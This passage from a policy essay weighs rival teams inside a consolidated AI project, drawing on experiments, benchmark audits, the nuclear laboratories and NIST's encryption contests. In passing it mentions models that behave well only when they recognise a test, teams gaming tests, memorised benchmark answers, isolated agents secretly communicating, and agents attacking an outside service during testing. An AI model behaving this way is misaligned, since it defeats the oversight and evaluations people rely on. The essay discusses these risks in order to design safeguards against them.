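An AI project with three alignment teams, a few large training runs a year and no clear way to tell which method is best could easily fall within this narrow range. But Rosenstock and colleagues also point out that people who keep investigating an unpromising option can protect a group without the group losing any information. In the table, sharing was harmful only because D stopped testing. A director who guarantees a team two years of funding for its method gets this protection even if the team reads everything its rivals produce.

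They also cite work by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, who added biased researchers trying to win others over. In that model, better-connected groups did better. An AI team whose budget depends on its method may be biased in the same way, so the project shouldn't isolate its teams so completely that nobody can contradict them.

### Breaks in contact

Researchers often have to choose among many possible designs. In *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, a working version of research they published in 2007, Lazer and Friedman simulated people searching for good answers to a complex problem, with less successful people copying more successful ones. Groups that spread information quickly did better at first but worse in the long run, because everyone soon settled on one good answer and stopped looking for a better one.

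In some experiments with real people, though, well-connected groups did better even on complex problems. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) offers one possible explanation. In its model, limited contact is best when people mostly copy each other, and close contact when they mostly combine different ideas into something new. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge were a case of combining, since each plant's output could be used as another's input.

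Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, tested whether people could get the benefits of both contact and separation by alternating between them. They put volunteers into groups of three and asked each person to find the shortest route through 25 cities on a map. Everyone had 17 attempts at each map, each lasting up to 50 seconds. In some groups, members saw each other's latest routes every time, in others they saw them every third time, and in the rest they never saw them. In a second set of trials, the computer also saved each person's best route so they could reload it.

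| Contact | Found the shortest route | Different routes a group tried | Found the shortest route, with saved routes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 33.3% | 21.4 | 39.1% |
| Every third attempt | 48.3% | 27.5 | 39.3% |
| None | 44.1% | 30.5 | 38.1% |

When people had no saved routes, groups with occasional contact found the shortest route more often than groups with constant contact. They also found it more often than groups with no contact, and although that difference could be due to chance, their average route was clearly shorter. Even the person with the best route in a group improved most when they saw the others' routes after a break from contact, perhaps because someone with a worse route overall had still found a good way through one part of the map.

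The advantage disappeared when people could save their best routes, because they explored less and kept returning to the saved ones. The same could happen to AI teams, which always keep their best model and code. Separating the teams may achieve little if each one just makes small changes to its last success. The project may also need to pay someone in each team to start again with a different idea.

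The task was also much simpler than AI research. Each player got an exact score immediately, and the groups had only three people. The experiment is good evidence that the timing of contact matters, but it doesn't show how many months AI teams should spend apart.

An earlier experiment by the same three researchers suggests that what people share matters too. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) gave groups of 16 people a problem that required both gathering facts and working out an explanation. Tightly connected groups gathered a wider range of facts but produced a narrower range of theories. A project's rival teams could therefore share measurements freely but wait longer before sharing theories and methods.

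Contact appears to have similar effects outside the laboratory. *Social Centralization and Semantic Collapse* (2020) describes a contest run by Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani, in which 733 programmers worked on one algorithm. Programmers who could see each other's unfinished code quickly adopted the most successful approach, while those who worked alone tried a much wider range. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) summarises research on published claims about how drugs affect genes. Claims from communities centred on a few scientists were much less likely to hold up in later experiments, because the studies behind them were not independent.

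### What an AI project should share, and when

This evidence favours open discussion inside each team and limited contact between teams. *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (2023) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model. Tightly connected groups with slow, occasional links between them did much better than groups with only strong links, because they kept enough variety to adapt when conditions changed.

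A consolidated project could apply different rules to different kinds of information.

| Information | When other teams get it |
| --- | --- |
| Safety faults and security breaches | At once |
| Errors in shared data, chips or measuring tools | At once |
| Ordinary engineering improvements, such as faster code | Every few weeks |
| Alignment methods and their results | At set comparisons, after every team has fixed its results |
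| Secret tests | Never, if the team builds models |

Before a comparison, each team would write down what it claims, how it tested the claim and what would have counted as failure. It would then deposit its model and results with an office that no team controls, and could not change them afterwards. The teams would read each other's work only after every team had done this. For example, if three teams audit the same model for a hidden goal, each should submit its verdict before seeing the others. If the verdicts disagree, the project can look for the reason in the differences between the teams' methods.

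The end of a training run or another major stage would be a good time for teams to compare work, because each team then has a result it can commit to. Longer gaps between comparisons preserve more variety but slow the project. With comparisons every six months, a team would learn of a rival's discovery three months late on average. A project with a short lead over foreign competitors would find that delay hard to accept, so its teams should share ordinary engineering improvements sooner.

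Safety faults are different because delay can cause harm. If one team discovers that its model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the team should tell the others that day which situations exposed the problem, so that they can check their own models. It doesn't have to explain its training method. The other teams should have to reply in writing within a few days, because a team can know about a fault and not act on it. The Air Force knew about the faulty turbopump in its missiles and kept flying them with the old bearings.

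Immediate warnings carry a risk, because if every team trains its model on the examples in the warning, the models may learn to handle those examples correctly but still have the fault. The office that receives the warning should therefore hold back some examples and use them later to test whether the repairs worked.

These rules would limit the regular meetings that Hastings-Woodhouse recommends for safety teams. Meetings are a good way to exchange warnings and facts, but discussing half-finished methods would push the teams towards the same ones. Testers need more access than builders. They can examine every team's model closely as long as they don't carry one team's methods to another, much as the two American weapons laboratories review each other's warheads but keep separate computer codes.

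A firewall must separate AI agents as well as people. METR and Redwood Research found in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated from each other had communicated (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Even agents that stay apart may not benefit from separation in the way people do. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026) found that temporary disagreement helped groups of GPT-4o mini, but helped groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the models revised their underlying judgements as well as their wording. Both are old, small models, so a project would have to repeat the test with its own models.

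People can't forget a rival's method once they have read about it. The EHT needed its blind stage only once for that image, but an AI project would need independent judgements for years. It could keep a small team out of the early comparisons and ask for its opinion when the others all agree. That team would still receive every safety warning, but it would fall behind on methods. The project should therefore use it to question the others' conclusions rather than to build a competing frontier model.

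## What goes wrong when one office picks the winner?

Sealed results and information firewalls keep the teams independent only until someone compares their work and decides which teams get more chips, which ones close and whose model the project deploys. A single office that makes all these decisions with one set of tests can remove most of the variety the project has paid for, even if its staff are careful and fair.

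### How a selector makes its teams alike

Teams adapt to the office's criteria long before it picks a winner. Suppose the office ranks models by how rarely they help with harmful requests. A team that studies whether models hide their aims gains no points for that work, so its leader will be tempted to move people to work that raises the score. If every leader does the same, the teams will end up with similar approaches even without seeing each other's methods.

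An office is also likely to stop work it doesn't understand. The people who run it know how to test familiar methods and recognize good early results from them, but they may have no suitable test for a new one. The Navy rescued thermal diffusion as an outside backer, but no outside backer can rescue a rejected method if the office controls all the money.

Finally, the office may pick a model with a fault that the shared tests missed, and that fault can reach every department at once.

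### More teams, more chances to pass a bad model

Suppose each team's model independently has a 50% chance of being sound and a 50% chance of having a dangerous fault. The office's test passes 80% of sound models and 20% of unsound ones. The office deploys one model that passes, choosing at random if several do, and deploys nothing if they all fail.

One in five passing models is unsound, however many teams there are. A single team's model passes half the time, so with one team the office deploys an unsound model 10% of the time. With four teams, at least one model passes 94% of the time, so the chance of deploying an unsound model rises to about 19%.

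| Arrangement | Deploys a sound model | Deploys an unsound model | Deploys nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One team, one test | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Four teams, one test | 75% | 19% | 6% |
| One team, two independent tests | 32% | 2% | 66% |
| Four teams, two independent tests | 76% | 5% | 19% |
| Four teams, two tests with the same blind spot | 75% | 19% | 6% |

The extra teams nearly double the chance of producing a good model, but also the chance of producing a bad one. At least one of the four models is sound 94% of the time, but the office deploys a sound one only 75% of the time because it can't reliably tell which models are sound. More teams could not raise that figure above 80%.

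A second, independent test helps much more. A sound model passes both tests 64% of the time and an unsound one 4% of the time, so only about 6% of the models that pass both are unsound. With one team, requiring both tests also blocks some sound models, which lowers the chance of deploying one from 40% to 32%. With four teams the chance doesn't fall, because another team often has a model that passes. Rival teams therefore make strict testing more practical, which may be a better reason to have them than the hedge alone.

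None of this works if the second test misses the same faults as the first, because the same models would pass both and one in five of them would still be unsound.

The example also assumes that teams don't learn to beat the test. If they did, and half of the unsound models passed instead of a fifth, 38% of passing models would be unsound. The office would see its pass rate rise and might think the teams were getting better at alignment.

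### Why the winner looks better than it is

Many tests produce a score, and the obvious choice is the model with the highest one. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the best estimate will, on average, turn out worse than its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average zero. This happens because the option that comes first is more likely to be one whose error was in its favour.

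Suppose four models all have a true safety score of 70, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the four measured scores will average about 75. On average, the winner's score is too high by 0.85 standard deviations with three equal options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let V be an option's estimate and μ its true value. Let w be the option with the highest estimate and b the one that is truly best. Then

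V(w) − μ(w) ≥ V(w) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b).

The first step holds because b is truly at least as good as w, and the second because w has the highest estimate. The last quantity averages zero because the estimate for b is unbiased, so the winner's overestimate averages zero or more.

The overestimate shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time and is too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average. At two standard deviations apart, the figures are 92% and 0.21. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a reader found the error.

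The top scorer may still be the best choice. The danger is believing its score when deciding whether it is safe enough to use. If the project requires a score of 72, none of the four models in the example deserves to pass. A single model would pass by luck 34% of the time, but at least one of the four would pass 82% of the time. Marks (2013) calls a related effect the "Satisficer's Curse": when people choose an option because its estimated value exceeds a threshold, they overvalue it. A project with only one team has this problem too.

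The curse is weaker when all the estimates share the same errors. Suppose two equally good models each have an even chance of scoring too high or too low. The higher score is too high 75% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 50% of the time if their errors always match. This helps little when a project makes the choice only once, because a shared error can make every model look safe, and the office would see no disagreement as a warning sign.

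Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what people expected beforehand, pulling harder when the estimate is less reliable. Suppose earlier models had true scores averaging 60, with a standard deviation of 5, and the test's error has the same standard deviation. A new model that scores 70 then gets an adjusted score of 65. Ben-Haim points out that someone has to supply the probabilities. That is hard for frontier AI, because nobody has a long list of models whose true safety later became known.

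The adjustment can also count against new methods. If the office tests an unfamiliar model less precisely, with an error of 10 points, a raw score of 72 becomes about 62, and the familiar model wins despite its lower raw score. That ranking is right on the evidence available, but an office that always stops there will rarely learn whether the new method was better, so it should test the unfamiliar model more before deciding. It should also retest the winner with material not used in the choice, because the new score won't be inflated in the same way.

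### A test that rejected correct answers

The example above assumes that the office knows how often its test is wrong, but developers who used SWE-bench Verified didn't know this about their test. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. The model receives a description of a fault and writes a repair, which must pass tests that the model never sees. Three engineers had separately reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024, and companies across the industry used it to compare their models.

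OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82. The rate is probably much lower in the rest of the set, since OpenAI picked problems that models often failed, but those 82 alone make up 16% of the full benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so flawed problems could easily have decided which of two leading models came first.

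In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description, so a working repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The description of one problem covered a single fault, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three.

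Models could sometimes pass these tests by reproducing a memorized repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included details from the software's later release notes. OpenAI also found that models from Anthropic and Google could reproduce some repairs or problem descriptions. An office that relied on this benchmark might have preferred a model that had memorized the expected answer to one that found a different but correct solution, which would especially disadvantage a team with an unusual method.

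OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 tasks to be broken, while experienced engineers counted 249.

Both audits concerned programming ability, so they aren't direct evidence about the quality of alignment tests, but they show that a test can still contain many errors after expert review and wide use. The second audit also found tests that would accept incomplete repairs. An alignment test that similarly passes flawed models is more dangerous than one that rejects good ones. An office could easily miss this fault if it investigated only the models that failed, so it should also examine a sample of those that passed.

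### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

In the 2000s, Los Alamos and Livermore competed to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which was to replace an older warhead on submarine missiles. Both produced good designs, but the contest damaged relations between them. According to the National Academies, the aim was a reliable, safer and more secure weapon that was easy to manufacture with fewer hazardous materials and that the laboratories could certify without a nuclear test.

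The laboratories began an 18-month study in May 2005. According to *Dazed and confused by RRW part 4* (2006), they submitted preliminary designs the following March and revised them after a round of reviews in May. Aviation Week reported that in December a council of senior officials from the Pentagon and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the laboratories, decided to go ahead. The NNSA chose Livermore's design in March 2007.

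World Politics Review's *Administration Moves Forward With Controversial New Nuclear Warhead* notes that the winning entry built on a design that Livermore had exploded underground in the 1980s but that never entered service. That test was a real advantage, since nobody would be able to explode the new warhead. A ban on full tests may therefore favour older ideas, because nobody can now collect the same evidence for new ones. An AI project that can't test alignment properly may lean towards established methods for the same reason.

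Each team had to criticise the other's design in a large meeting, in front of officials from the Defense Department and the NNSA. The criticism led to substantial improvements in both designs. But the National Academies committee found that having the teams criticise each other early and in front of that audience caused lasting resentment and a mistrust of the NNSA that persisted when the committee reported in 2015. The committee thought the scientists and engineers should have had a chance to review each other's work and answer criticisms among themselves before the formal presentation.

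Congress cancelled the programme before either laboratory had built a prototype, so the contest never showed whether the officials had picked the better design.

The committee advised the NNSA to put the requirements, objectives and selection criteria for future contests in writing before any work began. It also wanted the laboratories to finish their technical review of each other's designs before outside officials saw the results. The National Academies expected these changes to add no cost. Senior staff at both laboratories told the committee that they supported competitions, as long as the guidelines were clear from the start.

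The laboratories' yearly reviews of each other's existing weapons have gone better. The reviewing team reports only to the laboratory director who asked for the review, and no funding depends on its findings. Laboratory directors told the committee that the reviews worked because there was "no winner and no loser". An AI project can't run its whole selection this way, since some teams have to lose, but it can hold technical reviews well before any funding decision.

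### A public contest with a backup

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave outsiders a much larger part in choosing new encryption methods. Future quantum computers may be able to break much of the encryption that protects internet traffic, so NIST has been looking for replacements since 2016. NIST's *Fourth Round Status Report* (2025) calls the search a "public, competition-like process". Designers published their methods, researchers anywhere could attack them, and NIST explained its criteria and decisions.

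In 2022 NIST chose four methods and kept four others under study. Within weeks, two researchers in Belgium published an attack that broke SIKE, one of the methods under study, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. SIKE had survived years of expert scrutiny, so an office that depended on its own staff might well have missed the weakness.

NIST's main method for general encryption, ML-KEM, relies on problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In March 2025, NIST selected a backup called HQC, which uses error-correcting codes instead, because a mathematical discovery that breaks ML-KEM would probably leave HQC intact (NIST, 2025). HQC needs more computing power, and NIST still recommends ML-KEM for general use. SecurityWeek explains that NIST also has a backup for digital signatures, which is larger and slower than the main method but uses different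 mathematics.

Outsiders can also dispute NIST's decisions. In a public mailing-list thread called *Classic McEliece*, Bernstein (2025) complained that NIST's report had overstated one of that method's resource requirements fourfold, and asked for corrections. NIST replied within a week. Bernstein was not a neutral critic, because he had helped to design Classic McEliece and NIST had turned it down, but other specialists could check his figures. In July 2026 the International Organization for Standardization adopted the method, according to a company press release in FinanzNachrichten's *Post-Quantum's Algorithm*. Users who disagree with NIST can therefore follow another standard, but departments that get their AI from a consolidated project would not have an alternative.

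Encryption is easier to judge than alignment, because anyone can confirm that an attack works by running it. A secret AI project couldn't publish its models for everyone to attack, although it could admit outside specialists with security clearance. NIST also had more than eight years to work on the problem before it chose HQC.

Even so, the backup, HQC, is late. NIST published the ML-KEM standard in 2024 and expects to finish the HQC standard in 2027. If someone breaks ML-KEM before then, NIST will have no finished standard that does the same job using different mathematics.

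### Which remedies are worth the cost?

Setting the criteria in advance takes almost no effort and stops an office from changing the rules to suit a favourite. But teams will aim at whatever the office writes down, so it should publish its aims and how it will decide, while keeping the individual tests secret. If it discovers that a criterion is wrong, it should announce the change before it sees the next set of results.

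Several judges are better than one if they use different tests and any of them can block a model. Averaging their scores would let a good result on one test hide a failure on another. Adding vetoes helps only up to a point. In the example with four teams, a third independent test would cut the unsound share of passing models to 1.5%, but the project would deploy nothing 30% of the time. The judges should also come from different backgrounds. A British reviewer who had never worked on weapon systems found a mathematical error in an American warhead's arming system that several in-house reviews had missed. Judges from outside the project would also be harder for its director to overrule.

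Mutual critique also takes little work, and the warhead contest is fair evidence that it improves designs even when the teams resent it. Rivals know where to look for faults, and the committee thought people often find their own mistakes while preparing for a review. But a team that wants to win has a reason to exaggerate its rivals' faults, so the selector should count only those that a judge can reproduce, and give the criticized team time to answer. The critique won't compromise the teams' independence if it happens after they have all submitted their results.

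A funded runner-up is the most expensive of these remedies, and the only one that helps after the office has made a mistake. In the example with one test, a passing model has a 20% chance of being unsound, but two passing models have only a 4% chance of both being unsound. If the winner is unsound, the runner-up still has an 80% chance of being sound. But running both at once raises the chance that at least one unsound model is in service from 20% to 36%. The project should run both only where a bad model can harm nothing outside the departments that use it, and otherwise hold the runner-up in reserve.

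The model with the second-highest score may be a close copy of the winner, so score alone shouldn't decide the runner-up. NIST accepted a slower backup because it was likely to fail for different reasons. An AI project would have to choose its backup on the same basis and keep it tested and up to date so that departments could switch to it at short notice.

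## Would rival teams race each other at the expense of safety?

A team that expects an office to pick one winner has a reason to hurry, and it can save time by skipping safety checks. One of the main arguments for merging the AI companies is that it would stop them from racing each other, but a project that sets up rival teams may recreate that race internally.

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson expect a merger to reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by much, because teams within the project could still race each other and because regulation could restrain separate companies without a merger. They worry about racing because it makes developers less willing to invest in safety and makes it harder to slow down between human-level AI and much more capable systems, when they think safety work is particularly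 valuable.

Hadshar and Davidson also point out that competition can reward safety. It gives companies a reason to look for faults in each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. Hadshar and Davidson don't claim to know whether these benefits outweigh the pressure to hurry.

Only some of these rewards would remain inside a single project. Rival teams could still examine each other's systems, with fuller access than companies allow. But a team in a secret project has little public reputation to protect, and government departments may have to use whatever model they get. Losing could also be worse for a team than for a company, because a company with the second-best model can still sell it, whereas the project may close the second-best team.

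### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in 2023, listed the protections its models would need as they became more capable. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, it replaced that pledge with what Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes as more flexible responses.

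Anthropic's main justification was that the danger depends on what all the leading developers do. It argues in the new policy that if one paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes that passage and Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

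This is good evidence that competition can weaken a promise, even at a company that had made restraint part of its identity. It is weaker evidence that competition changes behaviour, because a company can still pause without having promised to. The original promise may also have been less firm than it sounded. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, debated whether such commitments had ever meant pausing while others did not.

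Anthropic's reasoning would apply inside a consolidated project if each team decided for itself whether to stop, as the Army and the Air Force did over their faulty turbopump. Only the Army stopped flying, although the Secretary of Defense could have grounded both Jupiter and Thor until the pumps were fixed. If the project's director stopped every team at once, the reasoning would not apply, because no team would fall behind another.

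### What racing does to the quality of research

Structural biology is one of the few fields with an objective measure of how carefully researchers did their work. Its researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 newly solved structures. They predicted how often other scientists would cite each one, using only what researchers could have known beforehand, such as the protein's species and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared promising structures, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with unpromising ones at the 10th.

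Teams were about 60% more likely to race each other on promising structures. Researchers finished these structures about two and a half months sooner, but the quality of the structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

The promising proteins may simply have been harder to solve. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. These groups care less about being first. The quality of their structures also fell as proteins became more promising, but less steeply. Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the two kinds of team to competition, and consider their estimate of 0.4 standard deviations conservative.

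They also ran an experiment with 309 structural biologists, who each imagined having early results for a project. Some read that another team was very probably doing similar work, and others that almost certainly nobody was. Those with a likely rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of six precautions. These results only show what scientists say they would do, but they are consistent with the protein data, and scientists in most other fields surveyed answered similarly.

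Even a mild penalty for losing can make people rush. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a protein structure were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although the winners received more attention. Teams in an AI project could therefore still race each other even if the project doesn't shut down the losers.

The reason for rushing can be written as a simple rule. Let g be what a team gains from another month of careful work, h the chance that a rival finishes during that month, and L what the team loses by coming second. The team should keep working only if

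g > h × L.

Suppose a month of checks would add 3 points to the value of a team's result, a rival has a 10% chance of finishing in that month, and the penalty for coming second is 50 points. The expected loss from waiting is 5 points, so the team submits its work unchecked. If the penalty were only 20 points, the expected loss would be 2 points and the team would do the checks.

In structural biology, later researchers eventually made up most of the lost quality by redoing the work. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971, so it would have been cheaper to let the first team take its time. There may be no chance to redo the work on a powerful AI system that has escaped control. The protein results also suggest that teams would hurry most over the work that everyone considers most important, which in an AI project would probably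 include its most powerful systems.

### What happens when more rivals enter

More rivals can also discourage people, because each has a smaller chance of winning. In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) studied 9,661 contests on TopCoder, a website where programmers had 75 minutes to solve three problems. The site divided entrants into online rooms of up to 20 people, who competed directly with each other. Nearly all rooms held 15 to 20, and the number varied largely by accident, because some people signed up but didn't appear. This let the researchers compare rooms of different sizes working on the same problem, after adjusting for entrants' skill.

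They also separated problems that needed one kind of knowledge, such as geometry, from problems that needed several. The latter had no standard solution, so it was less clear which approach would work.

| Type of problem | Change in average score per extra rival | Change in best score per extra rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All problems | −4.6 points | −0.9 points (could be chance) |
| One kind of knowledge | −8.1 points | −5.5 points |
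| Several kinds of knowledge | −2.3 points | +2.2 points |

The average score was about 283, so each extra rival lowered it by a little under 2%. Boudreau and colleagues interpret the fall as reduced effort, although they could observe only scores. On the combined problems, the chance that somebody would find an unusually good solution offset the fall. The gain of 2.2 points is small enough to be due to chance, but the difference between the combined and simpler problems probably is not due to chance.

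These figures can't reliably predict the effect of going from one AI team to four, because the contests were short and already had at least a dozen rivals. They do suggest that the best result and the typical result can move in opposite directions. A hedge depends on the best result, but a project that runs every team's system also has to worry about the others, and the average entry got worse on both types of problem.

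### Each system as a draw from an urn

One reader who replied to Hadshar and Davidson's article argued that more projects would add danger even if no team hurried. The reader compared building a very capable AI system to drawing a ball from an urn that contains some safe balls and some dangerous ones. More projects mean more draws, so if a single dangerous system can cause a catastrophe, the reader argued, the world needs fewer projects under tighter control.

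The formula that makes parallel research attractive, 1 − (1 − p)^n, also applies to disasters, where p is each system's independent chance of causing irreversible harm and n is the number of systems. If each of four systems has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one causes such harm is about 19%.

| Arrangement | Chance of irreversible harm |
| --- | --- |
| One team runs one system | 5% |
| Two teams each run a system | 10% |
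| Four teams each run a system | 19% |
| Five separate companies each run a system | 23% |
| One team runs a system after three others audit it | 0.6% |

The last row assumes that each auditing team independently catches half of all dangerous systems, and that the project never runs a system an auditor has caught. Auditors who build nothing add no draws of their own. If all three auditors had the same blind spots, together they would catch only half of the dangerous systems, and the risk would be 2.5%.

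The argument applies fully when every team runs a powerful system. It applies much less when an independent office must approve each team's system before it can go further. If the office approves only one system, the project takes on the risk of only that system, however many candidates the teams prepared. But if the office's test is weak, having more candidates makes it more likely that a bad one will pass. Approval also has to come early. OpenAI's agents were still being tested when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so a check just before public release would have been too late. A team should need approval before it lets a very capable model use tools, reach outside networks or do the team's own research.

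Similar teams add less danger than different teams do, but also less protection, because their systems can fail for the same reasons. Suppose a flaw common to all four systems has a 3% chance of making them all dangerous, and separate risks bring each system's total to 5%. The chance that at least one is dangerous is then about 11%, compared with 19% if their failures were independent. If the four systems always succeeded or failed together, it would be 5%, the same as for one. But with the shared flaw, there is a 3% chance that all four are dangerous and the project has no sound system to help contain them. With independent failures, that chance is about six in a million.

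The argument also depends on the assumption that one bad system can do harm that the good ones can't prevent or reverse. If good systems could reliably contain a bad one, having several systems might be safer than having one. Nobody knows whether they could, which is a reason not to rely on them to do so.

Rivalry could also change the 5% figure. If racing raised each system's risk to 8%, four systems would have a combined risk of 28%. For four systems to be no more dangerous than one, rivalry and mutual checking would have to cut each system's risk from 5% to about 1.3%, which is a lot to expect. Unless the project has evidence of such a reduction, it should let several teams do research and audits but allow very few to run the most powerful systems.

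### Rules that could redirect the rivalry

Contest organisers have some control over how people compete. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) found that a range of rules could substantially change the results of tournaments. In the inequality above, a project can try to raise g (the value of careful work), lower L (the loss from coming second) or lower h (the chance that a rival finishes first).

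Giving teams credit for finding faults in rivals' models raises g, because a team that expects its rivals to search its model has more reason to check it first. TopCoder's programming contests had a similar rule. After the programming stage, contestants had 15 minutes to examine the code of others in their room and submit a test meant to break it. If the test succeeded, the challenger gained 50 points, the other programmer lost all the points for that problem, and the site then ran the same test on everyone's code. If it failed, the challenger lost 25 points, so a challenge was worthwhile only if the challenger was at least one-third sure of being right.

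An AI project should set a lower threshold for reporting. A team that sees a one-in-five chance that a rival's model is dangerous ought to report it, so there should be no penalty for an honest report that turns out to be wrong. Teams should also get credit for faults they find in their own models, or they will have a reason to hide them. Credit for a report should shrink if the team delays it, so that no team holds back a rival's faults until the models are compared.

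Removing the prize for finishing first lowers L. The project could set a date for each comparison, treat all teams that meet it equally, and guarantee every team's budget until the next comparison. The structural-genomics groups are encouraging evidence, because they showed less sign of rushing even though there were many of them. They also worked on simpler and less studied proteins, so the evidence isn't perfect.

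Money is only part of the prize, though. About two-thirds of the TopCoder contests offered no cash, and extra rivals lowered the average score in those too. Programmers cared about their public rankings, and the site's managers saw little difference in performance when there was prize money. AI researchers would probably still want to be first to build the most capable system, even without a bonus or extra chips. Removing the prize also makes the project slower. In the survey, scientists without a likely rival expected to take six months longer, and not all of that time would go into useful checks.

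A pause that binds every team reduces h to zero while it lasts. If one team finds a serious fault that others may share, all of them stop large training runs and stop using their most powerful systems, while safety work continues. Each team can restart only after an independent office confirms that the team's model doesn't have the fault, and the large runs resume together so that no team gains by being cleared first.

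Teams could abuse this rule. A trailing team might raise an alarm on weak evidence to slow the leader, and a leading team might hide a fault because reporting it would stop its own work. The office should order short pauses on modest evidence but require stronger evidence to extend them. A team that reports its own fault should keep its budget and chips.

A binding pause is the most important of these rules. The other two make careful work more attractive, but some teams may still take the risk, and a single team could cause irreversible harm if its system is capable of it. The pause also limits the number of chances for something to go wrong, since no team can run a new system while the fault remains unexplained. But the director must be willing to stop all the project's teams at once, even if a foreign competitor keeps going.

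## Do rival teams survive budget cuts, deadlines and agreement at the top?

A director who can pause every team can also close one permanently. When money is short, the second team is an obvious place to save. If a foreign rival is close behind, giving one team all the chips looks faster. Leaders who agree on the best method also see little reason to fund another. Livermore came under pressure from budget cuts after the Cold War. Google gave up its second AI laboratory because it was in a hurry.

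### Money: Livermore after the Cold War

By 1995 the United States had stopped nuclear testing and was shrinking its stock of warheads. Livermore was responsible for only four of the eleven designs still in service. Robert Galvin, a former head of Motorola, led a 23-person task force that spent ten months studying the Energy Department's laboratories, according to AIP's *Galvin Task Force Issues Report on DOE National Laboratories* (1995).

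Galvin's task force wanted Livermore to hand over its work on nuclear materials to Los Alamos within five years, and its support for existing warheads as conditions allowed. For several years, Livermore would keep enough weapons expertise to review Los Alamos's work while the government looked for another independent reviewer. The task force agreed that somebody had to check the warheads, but didn't think this justified two design laboratories.

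The Los Angeles Times' *It's Not Just a Question of Welfare for Scientists* called the debate that followed "as much political as scientific", because it involved California's economy as well as security and public spending. In September 1995 President Clinton decided to keep both laboratories because he believed the country would need them to check, without test explosions, whether its warheads still worked. The government also built the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser for fusion experiments, at Livermore. The end of testing had removed much of the demand for new warheads, but it gave Livermore a new purpose in checking the existing ones.

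In 2014 Greg Mello, a longtime critic of the weapons laboratories, still argued that the duplication was wasteful, telling a federal commission that Los Alamos and Livermore were largely redundant. Mello (2014) accepted that peer review was good, but thought that too much duplication encouraged laboratories to invent new missions. Politics made closures difficult, however. When another task force proposed a smaller weapons complex in the 2000s, people familiar with the sites warned that closing any of them might meet "fatal political opposition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Complex Reconfiguration* (2006).

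### Why review survived and competition didn't

The government kept both laboratories but stopped holding full contests between them. The National Academies committee counted a design competition as full only if it went from a new idea to an engineering prototype, but it did not require the prototype to be exploded. By that standard, there were no full competitions between 1992 and 2015. The Defense Department had not asked for a fundamentally new warhead, and Congress had long limited work on new designs.

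Promises from the top made little difference. Scheber and Harvey (2015), in *Assessment of U.S. Readiness to Design, Develop and Produce Nuclear Warheads*, point out that the Clinton and George W. Bush administrations both had a policy of keeping the ability to design new warheads. Yet most of the work the laboratories received was refurbishing old ones, which uses only some of the same skills. Scheber and Harvey wanted the government to do more warhead development, so they aren't neutral, but the National Academies committee was also worried, because it expected that in about a decade nobody at the laboratories would have hands-on experience of both designing and exploding a nuclear weapon.

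The committee recommended a series of contests in which the laboratories would build prototypes that would never enter service and test them without a nuclear explosion. Later in 2015 Congress created the Stockpile Responsiveness Program to keep all the skills of warhead design in use. The law doesn't require the laboratories to compete, and the programme's budget has been only tens of millions of dollars a year.

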